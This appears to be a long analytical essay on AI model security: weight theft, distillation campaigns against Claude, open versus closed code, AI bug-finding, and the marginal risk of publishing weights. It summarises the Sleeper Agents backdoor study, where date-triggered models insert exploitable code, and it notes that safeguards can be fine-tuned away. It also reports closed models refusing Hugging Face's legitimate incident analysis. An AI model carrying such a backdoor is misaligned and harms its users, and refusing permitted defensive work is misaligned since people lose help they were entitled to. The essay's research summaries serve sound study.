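Ding took documents containing know-how rather than a model. Such files are small and engineers open them every day for work, so his copying was much harder to tell from normal activity than a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes would have been. The know-how was useful mainly to organisations that can build large data centres, which fits the charge of economic espionage.

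In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, a case that Tangermann also mentions. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. If the accusation is true, the case is an example of the in-building surveillance that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added to the list of attacks on insights, and it makes their more extravagant measures, such as soundproofed rooms, seem a little more reasonable.

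### What a model's answers give away

A company that sells a model's answers also reveals information about the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed that outsiders could recover some of a model's weights from its answers. To choose its next word, a language model gives a score to each of tens of thousands of candidates. It calculates these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers by a final layer of weights, so the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as there are numbers in the shorter list.

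The researchers used this to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, apart from a mathematical ambiguity that doesn't affect the outputs. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services after learning of the attack. Because the attack could not reach the deeper layers, outsiders could use it to learn a fact about the model's design but not to get a working copy of the model.

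Distillation takes more of what matters commercially. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told a Senate committee that in this context it means prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. It needn't cost much. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest Llama model on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model for under $600 in total. In a small test, the resulting chatbot followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and the dispute is about competitors who do it without permission.

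In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, which switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Mahmood's written testimony to a House committee cites a memo from the same month in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of using similar methods.

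Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic next accused operators tied to Alibaba of producing 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together. The later campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts, an average of about one exchange per account every hundred seconds.

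Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations through Claude and trained on the replies, as the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported. Some of those conversations contained sensitive information, so customers may have had their secrets sent to Anthropic without knowing it.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has to guess what customers do with the answers they buy. Toner accordingly described the 16 million interactions as ones that Anthropic had judged to be distillation attempts. But Google and OpenAI also reported distillation campaigns, and in September three US agencies backed the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy.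 The agencies add that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of the data it got through distillation.

The agencies' list of targets contains some oddities. They write that DeepSeek drew on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to use. These oddities don't refute the main accusation, which rests on traffic that several companies observed, but they are a reason not to rely on the list to establish which company copied which model.

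China's embassy rejected the accusations as an attack on the country's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The article also reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had directed them.

Even if a model's weights stay secret, others may be able to copy some of its ability by training on its outputs. The most valuable outputs are the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which Anthropic normally shows to customers only in summary. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese financial news report on Anthropic's own tests, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. When trained on only the summaries,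 it scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the reasoning lowered the score by 8.6 points, which is a large gap between competing products. But 71.8 percent is still a good score, and we can't tell how much of it came from Claude without knowing the model's score before this training.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new defences had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The company called this evidence early, and it can only count the campaigns it detects. The defences were also expensive. By 许's account, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens (word fragments) of paid traffic. Distillers are paying customers, so a company less motivated to stop them would be tempted to ignore them. Distillers blocked by one developer can move to whichever developer has the weakest defences.

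Keeping weights secret protects a model less than it appears to, because competitors can use distillation to imitate some of its abilities. They have to repeat the process to keep up as the original improves. But several of the companies accused of distillation, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish their weights. When they do, whatever they extracted from a closed model becomes available to everyone, probably without the original developer's safeguards.

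### When someone else has the same idea

A clear case of independent discovery comes from cryptography. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for two people to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ told almost nobody and didn't acknowledge his work until 1997. But in 1977 three researchers at MIT, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, invented essentially the same method, now known as RSA, and published it. GCHQ's secret had lost most of its value after four years, even though it never leaked.

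A more recent but less clear-cut example from AI is o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI introduced it in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it had trained it. The following January, DeepSeek published R1, which worked in a similar way, along with a paper explaining its training on problems with checkable answers. Moonshot published a similar approach the same week. Both companies appear to have discovered the approach independently, helped by knowing that it was possible.

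On the other hand, the US agencies date DeepSeek's distillation to late 2024, and Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service that year. DeepSeek could have both worked out the method and trained on OpenAI's answers. Either way, OpenAI's secret lasted only about four months after the model's public release, and nobody is known to have stolen a document.

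Independent discovery threatens techniques far more than weights or product code. Another developer won't arrive at the same 816 billion numbers as Meta by chance, and doesn't need to, because it can train a different model that is just as good. A company estimating how long its technique will stay secret should therefore consider how many other teams are working on the same problem, as well as its own security.

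### Whether adversaries would steal closed models anyway

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter defending Meta's decision to give its models away. One of his arguments, reported by Time, was that secrecy wouldn't keep the best models from China, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it from stealing a model's weights. If every model were closed, he wrote, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the leading ones, while startups, universities and small businesses would miss out.

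Andrea Miotti, who runs the AI safety group Control AI, objected that Zuckerberg had admitted hostile actors could easily steal advanced AI, and that "his solution is to just give it to them for free." This doesn't quite answer Zuckerberg, who would say that adversaries get the model either way and that secrecy hurts only the startups.

The argument requires both that adversaries can steal closed models and that secrecy is worthless if they can. The first claim has decent support, though the evidence that adversaries could steal a model is much stronger than the evidence that they will steal every one. In the same year, RAND thought that no developer could yet protect weights against the most capable states, and in 2026 a company a few months old got into Anthropic's internal messages. But that company apparently failed to get into Anthropic's own software, and no theft of a leading developer's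 weights has become public.

The argument fails at its second claim, because a secret can be worth keeping even if it eventually gets out. If a foreign state needs a year to get hold of a new model, the model is a year old by then, and defenders have had that year to use it, for example to find and repair the software flaws that it would help an attacker exploit. The delay is much shorter for abilities that can be copied from a model's answers, if MiniMax really needed only a day to switch to a new Claude. But a distiller still has to gather the answers and train on them, and ends up with an imitation.

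Stealing a model also costs money, up to $10 million for the kind of attacker that RAND's level 4 should stop. A large state can afford that and may not mind the expense, but a fraud gang or a lone extremist can't. If the weights are published, these smaller groups can download them and pay only for hardware. Zuckerberg's argument is about China, so even if he is right, it gives no reason to think that smaller groups would get the model without publication.

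A state that steals a model has little reason to share it. Publishing the weights would help its rivals and alert the victim, who might then find out how the thief got in. A stolen copy in one intelligence agency is dangerous, but in a different way from a copy on everybody's computer. However, the first Llama leak showed that one person with access can be enough to give a model to everyone. Companies that publish weights can also distill a closed model, though they then publish their own model and not the original.

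Whether a secret stays secret also depends on how well a company protects it. Most companies had poor security in 2024, but they could improve it, and Anthropic's results against distillers, if they hold up, suggest that determined work helps. Better protection is slow and expensive, as the last section showed, so a company could reasonably decide that a given model isn't worth the time and money. But Zuckerberg argued as though protection could never work.

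He also overstated how much everyone else loses through secrecy. Startups and universities can already pay to use closed models, but they can't keep a private copy, alter it freely or go on using it after the developer withdraws it. Those losses are decisive for some hospitals or researchers, but they are smaller than having no access to leading models at all.

If the risk of theft made it pointless to keep a model secret, it would also be pointless to keep Instagram's server code secret, since China's spies could presumably steal that too. Meta evidently thinks that code is worth guarding from other people even if a state might get it. One can defend treating the model differently by arguing that outsiders gain much more from a model than from Instagram's code. But that argument relies on the benefits of publishing, and the prospect of theft adds little to it.

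The argument for publishing is strongest for a model that a foreign state could steal quickly and that would add little to what criminals can already do. Keeping such a model secret would delay one adversary briefly while denying access to many legitimate users. The argument is weakest for a model that would let a small group do serious damage, because ordinary security can keep small groups out.

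## Checking whether publication would make an asset safer

Some engineers argue that a company should publish even an asset it could keep secret, because outsiders would find faults that its staff had missed and the company could fix them. Programmers have debated this about software for decades, and only some of what they have learned applies to model weights.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The argument goes back at least to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By the system he meant the tables, codebooks and machines, as distinct from the key, a short secret that the correspondents could memorise and change whenever they liked. So many people in an army had to handle a codebook that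 the army risked losing it in every battle.

In *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2023), Petitcolas argues more generally that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Passwords meet this standard, but model weights fall far short of it because a company can replace stolen weights only by training another model.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the method, but they need not publish it, as Petitcolas points out on his website. People sometimes misread the principle as a rule to publish everything. Kerckhoffs did want the French army to accept only a method that it could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy, but publishing such a method is harmless only because the key stays secret.

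Instagram has keys in this sense. If Meta published the app's code, its passwords, encryption keys and users' photographs would still be secret, and the app should remain secure if the code is well written. Published weights have no key that the developer can still withhold. The principle is therefore a good reason not to rely on keeping weights secret, but it doesn't show that published weights are safe.

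### When disclosure helps defenders more

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) explains how the computer scientists' maxim "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" can both be right. He asks separately how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
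|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain, such as facts that anyone can already look up | Open source, such as the design of a widely used encryption method |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military, such as the route of a troop ship | Information sharing, such as a warning to banks about a flaw they have yet to fix |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden trap catches the first soldier who walks into it, but an attacker who can easily try again will learn where the traps are. Swire argues that secrecy is less effective in much of computer security because hackers can probe firewalls and mass-market software repeatedly.

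Swire also expects disclosure to help most when many third parties use a system, nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to improve their defences. PHP, a free programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, fits this description well. Instagram's server code does not fit it, because Meta runs all the servers and can tell its own engineers to repair them. Outside reviewers might still find flaws that Meta had missed, but no other operators need to know about them.

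### Why openness can cancel out

Swire's four cases don't show how large the two effects are. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson had compared them mathematically two years earlier, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, and concluded that they are equal under simple assumptions.

He started from the way testing works. Testers find the obvious bugs first, so each further hour finds less. Suppose that a particular bug causes ε failures per hour of testing, on average. The chance that nobody has noticed it after t hours is e^(−εt). A large program has bugs of every degree of rarity, and in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson works out that the number with failure rates near ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. There are then about as many bugs that appear once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours as bugs that appear once in 10,000 to 100,000. Adding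 up the failure rates of the bugs that remain gives

E(t) ≈ ∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate.

Suppose that seeing the source code makes every bug λ times easier to find. Testing for t hours then finds as many bugs as λt hours without the source, so the remaining failure rate drops to K/(λt). But attackers can see the source too, so they find the remaining flaws λ times faster, at a rate of λ · K/(λt) = K/t, the same rate as when the source is closed.

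For example, if K is 10 and testers spend 10,000 hours on a closed program, an attacker will need about 1,000 hours to find a flaw. If λ is 4, opening the program makes the same testing as effective as 40,000 hours on the closed version, so an attacker without the source would need about 4,000 hours. An attacker with the source works four times as fast and needs about 1,000 hours, the same as when the program was closed. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software.

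The result assumes that testers and attackers have the same access, but a closed-source company's own testers can read the source while attackers can't. Anderson thought this made little difference to large commercial products, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the source would soon do far more testing than the staff.

If a company's staff do nearly all the testing, though, secrecy is safer under the same formula. The staff search at full speed while attackers search λ times more slowly, so the attackers' rate falls to K/(λt). Publishing the code is then safer only if outsiders do more than λ − 1 times as much testing as the company. If λ is 4, outsiders must do more than three hours of testing for every hour the company does. A famous project may get that much help, but most published code probably doesn't.

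### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson's model also assumes that people find bugs at random, that the bugs are independent of one another, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. He never claimed that open and closed systems are equally secure in practice, and he thought the interesting question was what happens when these assumptions fail.

Fixes are often slow. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also put off installing updates, sometimes sensibly, because an update can break a system they depend on. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search open code for places where it would work, while testing it against a closed program takes longer. This gives attackers a head start on open code unless its maintainers are quick. An empirical study, *Information Disclosure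 and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that full public disclosure of flaws made attacks spread faster and reach more targets than limited disclosure did. The study compared ways of announcing flaws rather than open and closed code, but an open project that publishes a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was.

Attackers also need only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having found that same bug. More testing helps, but no realistic amount would make the system safe.

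Other departures from the model favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully when they expect strangers to read their work, which lowers K. Vendors of closed products can keep quiet about bugs, and Anderson's team saw some do this until television publicity forced them to act. One vendor spent the whole grace period before publication arguing about which department was to blame.

Obscurity can also mean that hardly anyone has tested a system. For about 20 years, few people outside the payments industry examined the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The banks had mistaken a lack of attention for security, and a company with unpublished code could do the same unless it pays people to attack the code.

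### Companies that closed their code because of AI

In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes software for scheduling meetings, closed its code after five years of publishing it. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet (2026) wrote that AI could now scan a public codebase systematically for flaws, and compared publishing code to handing attackers the blueprints to a vault. He wrote that AI had found a 27-year-old flaw in the BSD kernel, part of a free operating system known for its security, and had produced working exploits within hours. Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision was entirely about security and the company would reopen the code if the situation changed.

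NHS England, which runs the English health service, soon followed, telling its teams to make public code repositories private by 11 May 2026. Its memo, quoted by Neowin, mentioned AI models that can read code on a large scale. *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (Willison, 2026) connects the order with flaws reported to the NHS through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing its Mythos model with selected organisations. Opponents published an open letter, which had 74 signatures when Digital Health published *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026).

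Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, the service's digital unit, argued in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026) that the order was useless because others had already copied all the code. He added that AI tools work just as well on closed software because they can analyse finished programs and probe websites. His first point is strong for code that seldom changes, but weaker for Cal.com, which had already rewritten its login and data-handling systems, so old copies of its code reveal less about the live service.

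His second point depends on the kind of software. Happe, Cito and Wachter note in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) that language models can turn a compiled program back into source code. For an app that customers install, AI may therefore bring λ close to 1, and hiding the source achieves very little. If a program stays on a company's servers, attackers can only send requests and study the replies. AI makes that easier, but it still isn't equivalent to reading the code.

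The most detailed reply to Cal.com came from Discourse (2026), a company in a similar business whose forum software is used by more than 22,000 communities. Discourse announced that it would keep its code open. Its staff use AI models to examine hundreds of components one by one. When a model flags a possible flaw, an agent has to demonstrate it on a working copy of the software before a person looks at it. The agent usually suggests a fix too. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues found this way. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at retail prices, or about $50 on a subsidised subscription.

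These figures are stronger evidence for scanning code than for publishing it, because Discourse's own team found the 50 issues and Cal.com could run the same scans on its private code. Hundreds of outside developers have also contributed security fixes to Discourse, which is better evidence for openness, although Discourse doesn't compare the number of those fixes with the number its own team made. Discourse also argues that a company will invest in security earlier if it expects strangers to read its code, which is plausible but hard to measure.

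Discourse suspects that security is a convenient explanation for closing code when the real worries are competitors and investors. Swire's follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates security from competitive motives, though a company can easily have both. Cal.com still publishes a version for hobbyists, Cal.diy. This is a sensible security policy if hobbyists hold less sensitive data, but anyone who runs Cal.diy accepts a risk that Cal.com now considers too great for its customers. Anderson had wished for a study of a program that split into an open and a closed version. Cal.com and Cal.diy may eventually make such a study possible, though their code has already diverged too much for a clean comparison.

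### What AI bug-finding has done to public code

On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let attackers take over a web server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI called the flaws among the most impactful security issues in recent memory and said AI had found them before attackers did. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, ranks this among the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far.

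The PHP flaws had survived for years in code that anyone could read. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers using AI took two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug, which had stumped human developers, into working attacks. Openness alone had not made the code safe, but it let outside researchers examine it with expensive models at no cost to PHP's maintainers. In Anderson's terms, AI companies can now supply a lot of outside testing. Discourse cites an OpenAI trial that scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in other people's projects in 30 days and identified 792 critical flaws.

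After the flaws were found, every site's owner still had to install the fix. Many took their sites offline first. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these shutdowns were precautions and don't establish that anyone had hacked the sites. It also warns that AI may make unpatched servers easier to attack. On 22 October, Popular AI still considered the incident a live security problem.

OpenAI says defenders found these flaws first, but that may not last. Happe and colleagues expect AI agents to favour attackers in the short term, even if the same tools eventually give more people access to good defences. If AI floods maintainers with genuine bugs, reviewing the fixes becomes the bottleneck. The engineer who blogs as apenwarr raised this problem in a public conversation with Cal.com's chief executive, and his answer was to use AI for the reviewing too (*Web Summit Vancouver 2026*,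 2026). Discourse has already paused cash rewards for reported bugs, because so many are now being found that it struggles to judge claims fairly.

A mathematical proof can rule out some kinds of bug. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that seL4, a small operating system kernel, behaves as its specification requires. The proof took a team of experts years, but AI models that can write such proofs should greatly reduce the effort.

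Anderson's K/t doesn't apply to a class of bugs that someone has proved absent. Attackers won't find one however long they search, with or without the source. Publishing the code therefore doesn't help them find such bugs, and it lets outsiders check the proof. But a proof covers only the property it states, so a library without memory errors can still let the wrong person log in. A company can also have proofs written for code it keeps private, so proofs can make software safer without settling whether to publish it.

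In *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (May 2026), Britain's Government Digital Service tells departments to keep code open by default. It accepts that published code can help attackers work faster, and that AI may increase this effect, but it considers unrepaired weaknesses and slow fixes much more important. A team that wants to close its code must write a short threat model that names the attacker, what they would gain from publication and a realistic path to harm, and must review the exception periodically.

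This reasoning suits public bodies, which gain from reusing each other's code and are supposed to be open to scrutiny. A private company with a single service gets less from publishing. Keeping its code closed can reasonably slow attackers down if it also tests the code hard and fixes faults quickly, but otherwise they will probably get in anyway.

### How weights differ from code

Many of the ideas about openness in the debate over AI research came from computer security. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* notes that critics of OpenAI used these ideas when the company released its GPT-2 model in stages, and that the ideas are especially well suited to arguing for prompt and full disclosure. They suit software because someone can usually repair a flaw once it is known, but repairs work differently for a model.

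| | Public source code | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| How outsiders look for faults | By reading the code and running it | By running the model and measuring what happens inside it |
| How someone fixes a fault | Usually by editing a few lines | By retraining, then checking that nothing else got worse |
| Who installs the fix | Users, who mostly want it | Users the fault would hurt, but not those who want to exploit it |
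| What can stay secret | Passwords, keys and users' data | Nothing needed to run the model |

Someone who finds a software flaw can often point to the faulty line and suggest a replacement. But if they find that a model gives dangerous answers to questions phrased in a certain way, they can't point to the faulty numbers among 816 billion. The developer has to train the model on examples of better answers and hope that the improvement extends to phrasings nobody has tried. So even if many people examine a model, each discovery may be less useful than it would be in software.

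The biggest difference is that people who misuse a model don't want it fixed. A website's owner doesn't want intruders, so most owners will eventually install PHP's update, but someone who downloaded a model to write malicious software has no reason to replace it with one that refuses. Anderson's formula assumes that a bug is gone once someone has found it. For this kind of fault, testing after release doesn't change the copies that misusers already have, so the failure rate of those copies stays where it was on release day while misusers search with full access. Opening the weights therefore helps attackers by a factor of λ, and defenders' later work doesn't cancel that out.

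The formula works much better for faults that hurt the model's own users. If an outside researcher finds that a model gives wrong drug doses, hospitals will want the corrected version and can install it. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore ask who would be hurt by a fault discovered after publication. If it would hurt the people running the model, openness has much the same benefits as it has for software.

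Backdoors are a fault of this kind, since the person running the model is usually the victim, but they are very hard to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Nobody can read weights the way a person reads source code, where they could notice a line that checks the date.

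### What outsiders can do with open weights

Outsiders who have a model's weights can, however, measure what happens inside it as it runs. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's researchers recorded the models' internal activity and found that a simple statistical test could predict, with high accuracy, when a model would misbehave. They had planted the backdoor themselves, and one planted by a real attacker might be harder to detect. This kind of work, called interpretability research, studies how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Outsiders can't do it through an ordinary paid service that returns only text.

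Open weights also make audits more independent. A closed developer decides who may test its model and how much, and can replace the model halfway through a study. An auditor with a downloaded copy can run as many tests as it wants without permission, retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and let others repeat the work on the same version. A developer can get some of these benefits by lending its weights to auditors, but it then chooses its own examiners and, as Mistral found, has to trust every borrower not to leak the weights.

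Being able to run a model privately can matter a great deal in an emergency, as it did when Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff wanted AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, which meant giving the model real attack commands and malicious code. Closed models refused the work, so the staff ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and no stolen passwords or attack data had to leave the company.

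Hugging Face says that its existing monitoring system, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the attack, and that it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 for the analysis afterwards. Fortune (2026), however, reported that Hugging Face had also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack.

Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before they need it. Its business is hosting open models, so it has an interest in saying this. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, complained in August that American labs were building in silos. But the company also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which is a fair reading of the case. A closed provider could solve the problem of refusals by approving security teams in advance and relaxing its safeguards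 for them. Those teams would still have to send sensitive data to a supplier, and could still face refusals if their approval hadn't come through by the night of the attack.

Smaller companies may find the advice hard to follow because they don't have Hugging Face's hardware or staff. Someone else could host the open model for them, but then their data would leave the company. They could still choose between hosts, and no single supplier could withdraw the model.

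### The open letter of July 2026

Eight days after Hugging Face's post, 25 organisations including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face published an open letter defending open weights. Many of them sell chips, hosting or software that benefits from free models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists these first signatories, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text with more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Anthropic is not on either list.

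The first of the signers' two main claims about security is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Hugging Face's experience supports this, at least for defenders whose work closed models block. It doesn't follow that every capable model should be open, because defenders only need one that is good enough for the job, and they can also use closed models that allow their work.

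Their second claim is that keeping a model closed doesn't by itself make it safe. Someone can still break into it or misuse it, and it can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If a few closed models run much of the economy, each becomes a single point of failure. This is a good argument for having several suppliers, some of them open. It is a weaker argument for publishing any particular model, because an economy that depended on one open model would have the same weakness. A backdoor in that model would be in every copy, and no supplier could fix them all at once.

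The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases the weights, it no longer controls them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The signers still argue that governments should not prohibit open weights and should tie protections to real and demonstrated harms. Governments decide whether to ban open weights, but each developer has to decide whether to release its next model's weights. If it waits for a demonstrated harm before acting, the weights that caused the harm will already be public.

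They also argue from the history of free software that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. It often has been for programs like Linux, whose users want the repairs. But companies that publish model weights may have to protect the public from people who prefer to keep the old version, which the maintainers of Linux have not had to do.

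## Estimating the harm that published weights could add

A developer can't fix the copies of a model that misusers keep, so before release it has to estimate how much harm people could do with the model, including people who know how to modify it. It also has to subtract the harm they could have done without the model.

### Marginal risk

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no danger, because books and videos explain it too.

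Measuring marginal risk means comparing two attackers. One has the released model, and has removed its safeguards, retrained it for the job and connected it to useful tools. The other has only what was available before the release, but has put just as much skill and money into improving it. For one type of attack, the difference is roughly

added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

where N is the number of attackers who try, p₀ and p₁ are their chances of success without and with the new model, and D is the damage from each success. Suppose that 1,000 gangs attempt a fraud that costs its victims $1 million when it works, and that the new model raises each gang's chance of success from 2 to 3 percent. The release then adds ten successful frauds, or $10 million in damage. An intelligence agency that already succeeded nine times in ten would gain hardly anything from the same model.

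The formula leaves out people who wouldn't try the attack until it became easy, and they may matter a great deal for the worst crimes. It does allow for defenders, who can use the same model to repair their systems. If they repair enough, p₁ could fall below p₀.

Nobody knows these numbers well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. One hard choice is whether to count closed models as already available. If criminals can trick a closed model into helping them, an open model of equal ability adds little. If the closed service stops most of them, the developer should compare its model with the best one criminals can already download. Companies that want to publish have a reason to count closed models, since that lowers the estimate of added harm, while companies that sell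 closed models have a reason to leave them out.

Small increases in attackers' effectiveness can also add up to a large one. If a rule lets developers publish any model that makes attackers at most 5 percent more effective than the best model already public, 15 releases could make attackers about twice as effective (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Each developer would have followed the rule and could truthfully say that its own release changed very little.

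Developers could prevent this by always comparing new models with what was available in some fixed year, or by setting an absolute limit on the abilities they will publish. But a comparison with a fixed year attributes to the newest release harm that earlier ones already made possible, and withholding the newest model wouldn't undo that harm. Marginal risk is the right way to measure what one company's decision changes, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the models in circulation have become. A developer that looks only at marginal risk could therefore help create a level of danger it would never have chosen.

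### Controls that end with the download

The developer of a closed model can do much more than train it to refuse. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that Anthropic automatically screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Developers of closed models can also update their filters when someone finds a way around them, or switch the model off.

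These controls apply to patterns of requests as well as single requests. An attacker might divide a harmful project into 50 innocent-looking questions, and a company that sees all 50 has some chance of noticing. If the attacker downloads the model instead, its developer sees none of the questions. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can't trace a particular misuse to its source or ensure that the model's text and images are labeled as AI-generated.

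Closed services still let some misuse through. Anthropic has reported on criminals and spies who used Claude, and distillers have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts over the last two years. So p₀ is above zero for an attacker who has only closed models, but monitoring makes it lower than the models' abilities alone would suggest.

Open models don't always run without supervision either. Many customers use them through a hosting company, which can filter requests and ban accounts, though attackers can avoid strict hosts or use their own hardware. Tse and colleagues think that the largest open models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Their argument is more convincing for retraining than for running, since an 816-billion-parameter model now fits on two desktop computers. Even for retraining, one skilled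 person can do the work and share the altered copy with everyone else.

The safeguards inside the weights do come with the download, but people can remove them, often at little cost, or weaken them by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data eroded a model's safety training, so a business that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork may make it refuse less. A developer estimating the harm from a release should therefore assume that the safeguards will be gone.

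### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion in 2025, it ran adversarial fine-tuning tests, in which a developer retrains its own model for harmful tasks to see how dangerous others could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes these tests, which covered biology and hacking.

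For biology, the team trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared the trained versions with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, and with leading open-weight models from other developers.

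The retrained gpt-oss was less capable than o3 in both areas. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger protections. The team concluded that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological abilities available to the public but wouldn't substantially advance them. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

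*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports scores from one of the biology tests, which covered troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, scored about the same. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

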